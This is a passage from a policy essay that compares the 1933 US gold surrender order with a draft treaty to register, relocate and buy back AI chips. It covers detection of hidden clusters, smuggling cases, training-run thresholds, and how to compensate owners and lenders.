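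The collector's role would also last longer. A bank paid for a double eagle, sent it to the reserve bank and had nothing more to do with it. A cloud operator that took in a competitor's servers would house them for as long as the agreement lasted, and might learn a lot about the competitor's business. Independent data centres would therefore be better hosts, although the large cloud companies have most of the space.

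### The small-holding exemption

The $100 exemption left coins scattered among households, where they did not harm the government's policy. If 63 people had each kept $100 in coins and pooled them, they would have had $6,300, which could not have affected the price of gold.

If 63 owners each kept 16 H100s, the most the draft treaty allows outside monitored facilities, they would together have 1,008. If the owners colluded to connect them in one place, those chips could finish a prohibited training run in about 12 days. The chips would cost about $31.5 million at 2025 prices, or $500,000 per owner, but a well-funded company or a foreign government could still buy small lots through intermediaries.

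Article V lets owners keep small sets of chips only if they do not combine them, network them to get past the limit or rotate them among sites to avoid monitoring. Governments would have to make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales, which the drafters take to mean sales of more than one H100-equivalent. The drafters decided against registering every loose chip because they expect few to remain unaccounted for once governments have listed the larger clusters. The exemption would need policing that the 1933 order's $100 allowance did not, and the drafters' case for light policing depends on the register being nearly complete.

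### Registration, extensions and licences

Roosevelt ordered owners to deliver their gold in April but did not require sworn returns of gold holdings until August. Filing a return therefore meant admitting to having ignored the April order, as Campbell, the lawyer with 27 bars, objected in court. Chip owners would have less reason to hide their chips if they had to register them before they had to move them. The draft treaty sets the same 120-day deadline for registering and moving chips, but a national law could require registration first.

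*Executive Order 6260* (Roosevelt, 1933), which introduced the returns, required both the owner of gold and anyone holding it for him to file a return, and the holder had to name the owner. This rule is worth copying for AI chips. Companies often keep servers in buildings that other companies run, so officials could check the two returns for the same machines against each other. The order also made the returns public records that nobody could inspect without the President's permission. A list of chip locations would need at least as much protection, because thieves and hostile governments would want it, yet the treaty would require governments to share it with foreign inspectors.

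Officials could start the register without waiting for owners to come forward. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose recording who holds each chip from production onwards and checking buyers' identities. No one could have compiled such a record for gold coins that had circulated since the nineteenth century.

The April order let the Treasury extend the deadline for owners who faced extraordinary hardship. The August order allowed extensions for filing returns only up to 45 days from its date and treated each one as a temporary licence to hold the gold. A hospital whose diagnostic software ran on its own servers would have a good case for similar treatment. A gold owner could do little with an extra 45 days, but about 260 H100s could complete a prohibited training run in that time. The government could safely grant extensions only if the owner switched the chips off or let inspectors watch them.

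The draft allows exceptions for activities such as safety testing, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, but licensing chips for particular purposes would mean monitoring how they are used. Gold licensed to a dentist ended up in teeth, and an inspector could compare what he bought with the work he did. A chip licensed for medical imaging can do that job during the day and train a prohibited model at night. Officials would also need to check who really controlled the chips, since at least one refinery operated under another person's licence under the gold rules.

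The August returns included a question about why ordinary currency would not serve the owner's purpose. A similar test could be useful for chip licences, with owners having to explain why remote access to chips in a monitored facility would not serve theirs. A factory that could not tolerate a lost connection might have a convincing answer, but most companies that already rent cloud computing would not.

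### The official who signs the order

Woolsey, the judge in Campbell's case, threw out one charge because Roosevelt had in effect requisitioned gold, a power Congress had given to the Secretary of the Treasury. A chip order would be open to the same challenge unless a statute specified who could issue it. American law already gives the Commerce Department broad authority over exports of advanced chips, but a court that followed Woolsey would probably not read that as authority to order a company in Texas to move its servers to another building.

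Delay would be more damaging now than in 1933. Campbell sued on September 26, 1933, Woolsey ruled 51 days later, and the Treasury issued a valid order 42 days after that. Those 93 days would use up most of the 120 that the draft treaty allows. The Treasury could correct the mistake that quickly only because Congress had already given the Treasury Secretary the necessary power in March. Without a similar law already in place, a government that lost in court would have to go back to its legislature.

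### What sales records reveal

A double eagle had no serial number, and a bank could not tell who had owned it before. AI chips have serial numbers, and their first sale usually leaves invoices, shipping documents and bank transfers. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could match 15.7 million of about 20.2 million H100-equivalents, or 78 percent, to the companies that owned them using only public information. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for.

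Recent smuggling cases show that AI chip sales leave a good paper trail, but investigators may be slow to follow it. The Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) describes the indictment of Greg Lui, who owned a computer company near Los Angeles. Prosecutors allege that he told manufacturers his servers were for customers in Malaysia and Singapore, then had freight companies send them on to China. Their evidence includes an order for 27 servers with H100 chips for about $7.6 million, a packing list showing delivery to Kuala Lumpur, and an email in which an associate told a Malaysian official that all 27 had gone to China.

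If each server held eight chips, as is common, the order was for 216 H100s. At that price, $300 million would buy about 8,500, enough to complete a prohibited run in under a day and a half if one buyer had them all. The true capacity was probably lower because some of the hardware used the older A100. The shipments took place in 2023 and 2024, according to NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*, and the arrest came in October 2026. The records may be enough to convict him, but they did not prevent the shipments.

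A government also can't assume that the businesses keeping the records are honest. In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro, a large server maker, with diverting billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to China, and he pleaded not guilty. *Taiwan reportedly indicted NVIDIA employees for exporting prohibited AI servers to China* (Dent, 2026) covers a similar accusation against Nvidia's own staff. *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (EconoTimes, 2026) lists goods with changed labels and companies that looked legitimate. A corrupt sales manager could remove a whole cluster from the register, far more than a bank clerk pocketing a few coins could have taken in 1933.

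These cases are a biased sample because they include only people who were caught. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought 100,000 to 1 million H100s into China. That estimate is rough, but it is a better guide to scale. The range equals 0.5 to 5 percent of the world stock.

### Location checks

Officials could also use signals to check where chips are. In a ping-based check, a computer at a known place sends a signal to a chip, and the delay before the chip answers limits how far away it can be. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require some way of verifying where exported chips are, such as these signals, inspections or statements by the companies. *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, treats location verification as a leading proposal for enforcing export controls.

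The industry has given conflicting accounts of whether AI chips can be tracked. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia representatives had told him privately that the company could track its chips. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Nvidia's later promise to track chips at some foreign cloud providers makes Foster's account more believable.

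By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence act (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*), but Congress had not yet passed it. The bill would be only a partial foundation for a register. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post by Rehman (2026), who disclaims legal expertise, quotes the version that a House committee approved in March. That version covers chips that companies export or transfer abroad, so it would not reach a cluster that never left the United States. It also gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman objects that owners could prepare for the bill's "periodic" audits by moving chips out before the auditors arrived. Surprise visits would fix this, and the draft treaty allows short-notice inspections of suspected sites.

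Tracking existing chips would depend on a software update that owners could decline. Scher and colleagues suggest bundling it with security patches, which might persuade a business to install it but not someone hiding a cluster. A chip that is switched off or disconnected sends no signal, which would raise suspicion only if the chip was on the register.

### What buildings reveal

One H100 draws about as much power as an average American home, and a data centre has to get rid of the heat, whereas a hidden gold coin uses no electricity. Koopmanschap and Barten worked out how far power use and heat would help an investigator who had no records.

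| H100-equivalents | Power use | Cooling equipment visible outside | How common it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Rows of tall cooling towers | Rare on a building this small |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers on a roof or pad | Typical of hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary outdoor air-conditioning units | Found on 43% of US commercial buildings |

A data centre of 10,000 H100-equivalents needs only about 2,000 square metres. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of cooling towers beside a small building stands out in a satellite image. A program that classified satellite images found every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it, the largest of which used 3.2 megawatts. Four is a small sample, but the results are consistent with the difference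 in cooling equipment between large and small data centres.

Electricity records become less useful at about the same point. An estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide are above 10 megawatts, few enough to inspect, although smelters, hospitals and cryptocurrency mines also draw large, steady loads. At 0.1 megawatts, an investigator would have to search among millions of American businesses. Owners could also generate their own power, which would not appear in a utility's records. Even large sites are hard to find. Epoch AI's public search, which looked only for the largest ones, has located the buildings that house only about 15 percent of the world's stock, though an intelligence agency would do better.

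Chips in storage are even harder to find. A warehouse with 1,000 H100s in 125 crated servers doesn't give off unusual heat or use an unusual amount of electricity. Stored chips resemble the double eagles that people kept at home for decades, and investigators would depend on sales records and informants. The owner would eventually have to plug the chips in to use them, but might need to run them for only 12 days.

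Large holdings of chips would therefore be much easier to collect than gold coins were, but small holdings would not be much easier. Before issuing an order, a government would know where most computing capacity was and who owned it, which Roosevelt never knew about gold. To find holdings below about 10,000 H100-equivalents, it would have to rely on records and people, and without them it would have a poor chance of finding holdings below 100.

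### If 2 percent went missing

The gold programme worked even though a good deal of coin was not handed in. In January 1934, $287 million in coin was still outstanding, equal to about 7 percent of the Treasury's gold stock at the old price, and Roosevelt raised the price anyway. He needed to stop people from exchanging dollars for the Treasury's gold and from openly betting against the dollar, and hidden coins did not interfere with either goal. A hidden chip, however, threatens the treaty's purpose because its owner can use it without supervision.

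By the official count, about 54 percent of gold coin came back between March 1933 and January 1934. Even if governments did far better with AI chips, collecting or registering 98 percent of the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents, they would miss 404,000, about a quarter of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. That amount is within the range that smugglers may already have taken into China, so assuming a 2 percent shortfall is not especially pessimistic.

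The table shows how long those chips would take to reach the training limits in different proposals, using the treaty drafters' assumption that chips average half their top speed. The last two columns show what one hidden site could do if the missing chips were spread out.

| Training run (operations) | All 404,000 together | One site of 10,000 | One site of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴, the limit in the draft treaty | 42 minutes | 1.2 days | 12 days |
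| 10²⁵, the limit proposed by Al Ramiah and colleagues | 7 hours | 12 days | 117 days |
| 10²⁷, the limit in two looser proposals | 29 days | 3.2 years | 32 years |

All 404,000 chips would be hard to hide in one place because they would need about 400 megawatts. Spread over 404 sites of 1,000 chips, they would be very hard to find, and every site could break the draft treaty's limit in under two weeks. If the limit were 10²⁷ operations, each of these sites would be nearly harmless. This protection would weaken if developers learned to train one model across distant sites with slow connections, a trend Koopmanschap and Barten warn about.

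The compliance rate is a poor measure of success for chips. About 390 H100s, or 0.002 percent of the stock, could finish a run of 10²⁴ operations in a month. A government could collect 99.99 percent of the chips and still fail if the rest included a few clusters of that size. It could also succeed after collecting only 95 percent, if the rest were scattered among owners who never combined them. Officials would need to know how the missing chips were grouped, which is harder to learn than how many are missing.

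One illegal run on a hidden cluster would not necessarily be a disaster, because the drafters set their limit below the scale at which they expect models to be dangerous with current methods. That safety margin shrinks as training methods improve. If a government wanted only to slow the industry, a missing 2 percent would be a modest loss, and the comparison with gold would be much stronger.

### Publicity and patriotism

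In March 1933 the Federal Reserve Board threatened to publish the names of people who did not return their gold, but they could avoid this by returning it in time for the same number of dollars. The threat can explain only part of the gold returned, and nobody measured the effect of the appeals to duty that accompanied it.

Companies are sensitive to publicity too, but they have more to lose by complying. Nvidia had resisted tighter export controls for years before it announced tracking for foreign cloud providers. It did so about a year and a half after lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act, in a week when its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due before three congressional committees. Pressure seems to have worked slowly, and only for a measure that left Nvidia free to sell its chips. Senator Jim Banks also accused the company of spending $5 million on lobbying against another bill,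 which would have given American buyers priority, whereas households holding gold coins in 1933 had no lobbyists.

Publicity would also work best on the companies where it is least needed. Google or Microsoft would suffer if newspapers reported that it was hiding chips, but the government already knows roughly what they own. Small private resellers have little reputation to protect, and shell companies have none. For these owners, a better model is the gold order's criminal clause, which applied to officers and agents who knowingly took part in a violation as well as to the company itself.

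Appeals to patriotism might work better with employees. Scher and colleagues suggest that national leaders present the reporting of hidden chips as a patriotic or humanitarian duty, and that governments protect people who come forward. One person could hide gold coins alone, but a cluster of 1,000 chips needs people to buy, install, cool and repair it, and any of them might talk. The chance that someone will talk falls as the cluster gets smaller, and a state hiding a project could choose discreet staff.

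### Warning and flight abroad

Roosevelt stopped banks from paying out or exporting gold in early March 1933, a month before he ordered private owners to deliver theirs. The owners therefore had 26 days' notice but no lawful way to send their gold out of the country. Those who did escape the order had acted in February, on rumours of devaluation.

Governments would find it harder to surprise chip owners, because countries would have to negotiate a treaty, and probably pass laws, in public. Large installed clusters would be slow to move abroad. A company moving 10,000 H100s would have to find a building with 10 megawatts to spare, dismantle the servers and do without them in the meantime. Small shipments are much easier, as the route through Malaysia and Singapore showed. Scher and colleagues propose sending personnel to major data centres on the first day of the agreement to stop anyone from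 removing chips, but the 27 servers in Lui's alleged order would probably never have been in a major data centre.

A company could also shift its capacity abroad without moving any installed chips, by having its next order delivered to a foreign site. Some Chinese companies already rent Nvidia chips in overseas data centres instead of buying them. On November 17, 2026, the Commerce Department said it would restrict shipments of advanced chips to Southeast Asian countries including Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. EconoTimes describes what appears to be the same measure as a licence requirement for five countries, with an exception for businesses based in the United States. That exception makes sense in a rule meant to stop smuggling to China, but it would also let American companies lawfully send new chips abroad to avoid a collection order at home.

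An early export ban would have to cover new deliveries and transfers between branches of the same company, and it would work much better if the main destination countries adopted it together. The August 1933 order also let officials detain gold leaving the country while they investigated whether the owner held it legally. Customs officers could do the same with servers and check their serial numbers against a register, if the government had compiled one before owners knew that collection was coming.

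## Whether the 1933 method of payment would work for AI chips

A government that collected AI chips would still have to pay for them, and the 1933 rules are little help with that. Gold was money, and the law fixed the number of dollars in a coin or an ounce, so a bank clerk could pay an owner immediately in notes that were just as easy to spend. An AI chip has no official price, and a company that surrenders one also loses the income it would have earned from using it.

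Paying for gold also cost the government very little. The reserve banks issued notes in exchange for it, and the gold backed the notes. Chips cannot back a currency, so a government would have to pay for them out of taxes or borrowing.

### The price of 64 chips

Nvidia has never published a list price for its data-centre processors, according to IntuitionLabs, a consultancy. It sells them mostly through server makers and cloud partners, who negotiate their own terms. A government would therefore have to choose how to value the chips, and the choice would matter a great deal.

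Suppose a small cloud company bought eight servers containing 64 H100s in 2025 and has to surrender them two years later. Scher and colleagues give a 2025 price of $500,000 for 16 H100s, so the company would have paid $2 million, and an invoice would prove the amount. New H100s still cost about as much. *The market behind AI hardware*, the home page of Stoa's online marketplace, shows a quote of $1.95 million for 64 H100s in eight servers, though Stoa calls its prices illustrative.

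The government could instead pay the depreciated value, which is the purchase price reduced by an equal amount for each year of the machine's expected life. Some lenders assume a life of three to four years, while Nvidia argues that its most advanced chips can earn money for up to ten, according to Mint's *Nvidia wants AI chips to become fungible asset*. CoreWeave, a company that rents out Nvidia chips, uses six years in its accounts. After two years, the government would pay $667,000 for the 64 chips if it assumed a three-year life and $1.6 million if it assumed a ten-year life.

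Resale prices are closer to what a court would want to know, but they are hard to establish. Harrison's *What a Retired H100 Is Actually Worth*, an article for a company that resells used equipment, gives a range of $15,000 to $20,000 for a retired chip of this class. Laurent (2026) cautions in *Used AI GPU Prices 2026* that most published prices for used chips are asking prices, which vary with the seller and the condition of the hardware.

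Finally, the company could ask for the rent it would have earned. The research firm SemiAnalysis reports in *The Great GPU Shortage* that the rent for an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. At $2.35, 64 chips rented without a break would bring in about $325,000 in 90 days and $1,318,000 in a year, before the costs of power, space, staff and repairs.

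| Basis of payment | Calculation | Payment for 64 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase price | 64 × $31,250 | $2,000,000 |
| Depreciated over three years | One third of $2,000,000 | $667,000 |
| Depreciated over six years | Two thirds of $2,000,000 | $1,333,000 |
| Depreciated over ten years | Four fifths of $2,000,000 | $1,600,000 |
| Resale price | 64 × $15,000 to $20,000 | $960,000 to $1,280,000 |
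| Resale price and 90 days' rent | Resale price + $325,000 | $1,285,000 to $1,605,000 |
| Resale price and a year's rent | Resale price + $1,318,000 | $2,278,000 to $2,598,000 |

The highest payment is nearly four times the lowest, whereas in 1933 every bank paid $20.67 an ounce for gold. Even in January 1934, when the official price was most open to challenge, the market price was only about 1.6 times the official one.

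The last row of the table counts some income twice, because the resale price of a used chip already reflects the rent a buyer expects to earn from it. American courts also usually refuse to add lost profits when the government takes property outright, on the view that the government has taken the machine and not the business. The company's best claim would therefore be for the resale price, perhaps with rent or interest for the time it waited to be paid.

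Harrison's range may be too low, however. At $2.35 an hour, one H100 in constant use would bring in about $20,600 a year, more than its resale price. Idle hours and running costs explain part of the gap, but few owners would sell a chip that could earn back its price so quickly. Harrison's estimate also may not reflect recent rent increases. H100 rents were 35 percent higher in October 2026 than in January, according to figures from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*.

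The purchase price could also be too low. The Russian article *Доходность выше, чем у Bitcoin* (2026) cites data from the firm Silicon Data showing that in September 2026 Nvidia's B200, a newer chip, was selling for 158 percent of its launch price about a year after release. A government that paid the launch price for B200s would gain 58 percent, close to the 69 percent the Treasury gained on gold. The article also reports that the H100 had lost less than half of its original price in four years and that the older A100 had lost three quarters. A single formula for all chips would overpay some owners and underpay others.

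### Prices after the announcement

The order itself would change the prices. Many buyers of used H100s want to build clusters of more than 16 of them, and under the draft treaty they would need space in a monitored facility. Owners who did not want to move their chips would try to sell them.

Nobody has seen a ban of this kind, but there is some evidence of what happens to prices when supply exceeds demand. According to Philpot's *Used GPUs for AI*, used H100s sold for as much as $50,000 each in mid-2024, when new ones were scarce, and the price dropped sharply when supply recovered. At that peak, the 64 chips would have sold for $3.2 million. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* compares used chips with used Teslas, which lost 25 to 30 percent of their value a year after the company cut the price of new cars. According to that paper, prices kept falling until they reached buyers with quite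 different uses in mind.

If the price of a used H100 fell to $8,000 after the announcement, the company's 64 chips would be worth $512,000. Government lawyers could cite the ruling that Nortz lost nothing because he could not lawfully have kept gold coin or sold it freely. By the same reasoning, a company that could not lawfully run 64 chips in its own building would have lost only what a buyer would pay for them under the ban.

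A court should be reluctant to accept this. When an American court values land taken for a highway, it generally tries to ignore any change in price that the highway plan caused. For chips, this would mean using the price from before the government announced the order. Nortz's lawyers made a similar point with their example of the commandeered factories.

A court would also have better evidence of market value than the Justices had in 1935. The draft treaty would let people keep running existing AI models, so monitored data centres would continue to buy and rent chips lawfully. On December 1, 2026, S&P Global Energy announced daily price assessments for renting H100s and three other Nvidia models in the United States. CME Group (2026), which runs futures exchanges, had announced plans for contracts tied to H100 and B200 rents. These would give a court a public record of what an H100 rented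 for the day before an order. To turn that rent into a sale price, the court would still have to estimate the chip's running costs, idle time and remaining life.

Choosing the date for setting the price would be harder. Governments would probably negotiate for months before they signed a treaty, and prices might fall as soon as the talks looked serious. A date before the talks would avoid this effect, but it would ignore the value that chips lose through ordinary ageing. If payment were based on the last market price before the order, owners might also try to raise that price. *Mutual Funds and Commodity Pools for GPU-Backed Assets* (Herman, 2026) considers how traders might manipulate a thin market for chips. A company with 5,000 H100s would gain $5 million for every $1,000 it could add to the official price per chip, and a few sales between friendly firms might be enough to raise it.

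The government could also ban large private clusters as a safety measure and later buy the chips at the lower price that resulted. It could then argue that it owed nothing for the owners' loss because a lawful regulation had caused it. Chip owners would object, as Justice McReynolds did in the gold cases, that the measures formed a single plan. Their case would be strongest if officials had announced both measures together.

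### The precedent without the monetary power

The government won the Gold Clause Cases largely because Congress has power over money, which let Chief Justice Hughes treat Nortz's paper dollars as legally equal to gold coin. In the Campbell case, Judge Woolsey extended that power to gold bars because the government could turn them into money.

None of this applies to chips. They are not legal tender, no statute gives them a face value, and the Treasury cannot coin them. They are more like the bushel of wheat that Norman's lawyers described, because their usefulness does not depend on the law. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wants investors to treat computing power as a fungible asset, one whose units are interchangeable. If he succeeds, chips may come to resemble oil or copper, but trading a commodity on an exchange does not give Congress monetary power over it.

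A government would need another legal basis, such as emergency powers, a treaty or the Defense Production Act (a 1950 law that lets the President direct private industry for national defence). A chip owner's lawyers would also have no reason to concede that the government could demand delivery, as Nortz's lawyers did.

Some of the reasoning would still help the government. Hughes's rule that private contracts cannot limit the powers of Congress was not specific to money, since he supported it with a case about a railroad pass. Courts would probably also defer to Congress about whether private clusters were dangerous, unless its judgment was arbitrary. And owners would have to prove their losses, which Perry failed to do with his Liberty bond.

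These principles concern whether the government may act and give little guidance on what it must pay. Chips, unlike gold coin, have no legal equality with paper money, so the only remaining argument that their owners lost nothing is that they could not lawfully have kept them. That argument would justify almost any price. Courts would more likely apply the ordinary law on compensation. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that the government must pay when it takes physical goods, in that case raisins, just as it must when it takes land.

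### Paying too little or too late

Campbell went to court rather than lose about $74,000 by delivering his gold bars. The company with 64 H100s would lose between $293,000 and $613,000 if the government paid the three-year depreciated value and Harrison's resale prices were right. It could avoid that loss by selling the chips to a smuggler. To deter the sale, a penalty would have to outweigh the gain even after the owner discounted it for the chance of not getting caught.

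Small differences in the formula would add up. If the 3.4 million H100-equivalents held by smaller companies and unidentified owners were all the same age as the chips in the example and had cost as much, paying for them would cost about $35 billion at the three-year value and $106 billion at the purchase price. Owners in many countries could dispute the $71 billion difference. If each held 64 chips, more than 53,000 owners would have a reason to sue.

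The draft treaty's 120 days would be far too short to settle so many claims, and a delay in payment would be expensive for the owners. At $2.35 an hour, the 64 chips would bring in about $3,600 a day. After six months without chips or payment, the company would have lost about $659,000 in rental income, nearly as much as the entire three-year value. It would save on power and repairs but still owe its own rent and loan payments.

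The government could reduce the harm by paying a provisional amount on the day of delivery and letting the owner sue for the rest, as the United States can when it takes land. A published table of prices by model and age would also help if officials updated it often. The Treasury needed neither measure in 1933 because every ounce of gold was worth the same.

### Loans secured on chips

Many chips serve as security for loans, so a surrender order could harm people who never owned any. Exame's *Como chips de IA viraram lastro para para empréstimos e dívidas bilionárias* (2026) describes a loan of up to $8.5 billion that CoreWeave announced in March 2026. A company set up for the purpose owns the chips and owes the debt, which it is due to repay by 2032 with money Meta pays for computing capacity. Meta's payments depend on that capacity being available, so if a government took the chips, the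 payments would stop while the debt remained.

The lenders would then rely on the government's compensation for repayment. If the company with 64 chips still owed $1.2 million and received $667,000, it would have no machines and a debt of $533,000. Lenders who expected chips to last only three or four years would have lent less against them and would lose less. If Nvidia persuades them that chips last ten years, they will probably lend more, and a government will have to pay more for the loans to be repaid in full. Nvidia announced a $500 billion chip-backed lending programme in August 2026, with partners including the investment firms Blackstone, Apollo and KKR.

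Chipmakers could lose money as well. Mint reports that some deals in the programme may include a promise by Nvidia to cover part of any fall in the chips' value, and that Broadcom, another chipmaker, backed more than 80 percent of a $35 billion arrangement for Anthropic's computing capacity. According to Exame, Broadcom's filing describes the guarantees as conditional and limited. The terms of each contract would determine whether such guarantees cover a loss caused by a government.

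Banks are also making more loans backed by chips. *Banks chase risky chip loans* (Chuang and Liu) counts about $3.8 billion of recent loans in Asia in which banks played key roles, which is too little to threaten a banking system. The 1933 order put gold into the banks when they needed it, whereas a chip order that paid too little would take collateral away from them.

### Cloud contracts and the gold clauses

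When Congress cancelled gold clauses, it left the debts in place, so Norman still received $22.50 and the railroad kept the extra amount he had claimed. If a cloud provider surrendered its chips, it would have no machines to fulfill its contracts, so its customers would receive nothing and nobody would gain what they had lost.

Contracts to rent AI chips can run for years. Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* reported in August 2026 that CoreWeave had rented out its 2020 A100s on contracts running into 2029. Hughes's reasoning about private contracts suggests that a customer could not force a provider to keep unlicensed chips to fulfill such a contract. American courts have also usually refused to compensate people for contracts that a lawful requisition made impossible to perform. The provider might therefore be paid for its chips while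 a hospital or software company that depended on them received nothing.

Congress gave debtors and creditors a single rule in 1933. A chip law could do something similar by transferring each cloud contract to the monitored facility along with the chips, at the same price, for any use the treaty allowed. Customers who rented capacity for banned training runs would still lose their contracts. Most others would notice only a break in service.

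### The government's gain

Critics call the gold programme confiscation because the Treasury kept the gain from the revaluation. A government that resold chips could face the same charge, with more justification. If it bought the 64 H100s at $8,000 each after its ban had lowered their price, and sold them to a monitored data centre at $15,000 each, it would gain $448,000, or 88 percent. If it rented them out at $2.35 an hour each, the rent would cover the purchase price in about five months, before running costs.

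Roosevelt argued that the government should keep the gain because it would bear any loss. This argument suits chips better than gold, because nearly all chips will eventually become worthless and whoever owns them will bear the loss. But it would justify keeping a gain only if the government had first paid a fair price.

Government use of the chips could cause more resentment than resale. A company that surrendered its machines for the sake of safety would not expect a state laboratory to train models on them. The draft treaty would remove the most obvious reason for suspicion by applying the same training limits to governments, but the laboratory could still run existing models on hardware it had bought cheaply. A law could promise former owners a share of any profit from resale or rental for a fixed number of years. The gold orders contained no such promise. Passing on the whole gain would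 have cost the Treasury about $152 million on the gold that came in between April 5 and the end of 1933.

### Moving the chips without buying them

The draft treaty avoids much of this difficulty because it would let owners keep title to chips in monitored facilities. The company with 64 H100s would keep collecting rent and would gain or lose from any later change in their price. Officials would not have to value the chips, but they would have to pay for transport, reinstallation, and the time the chips were off. Thirty days without rent at $2.35 an hour per chip comes to about $108,000, compared with at least $667,000 to buy the chips by any of the methods in the table.

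Moving a cluster can still reduce its value. McNulty (2026) argues in *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth* that a cluster's worth depends on how it is set up, how well it is running and whether the staff who understand it are still there. She puts the failure rate of modern data-centre chips at about 9 percent a year, so about six of the 64 would fail in a year even if nobody moved them. Officials would need to test the chips before and after the move to avoid disputes with owners about who had broken them. The problem would be worse for very large clusters, but the draft would leave most of those where they are.

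Letting owners keep title could also leave some of them worse off. A company that bought its chips to train large models could use them only for other purposes and would have to pay for space in someone else's building. If a court treated the rule as regulation rather than a taking, the government might owe the company nothing. By Woolsey's test, an order to switch off chips that inspectors could not monitor would not be a requisition, because the owner would keep title even though he could not use the chips.

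Governments could let owners choose between moving their chips and selling them at a published price. Owners' choices would also help officials correct the prices. If nearly all owners of one model sold their chips while nearly all owners of another moved theirs, the price was probably too high for the first model or too low for the second.
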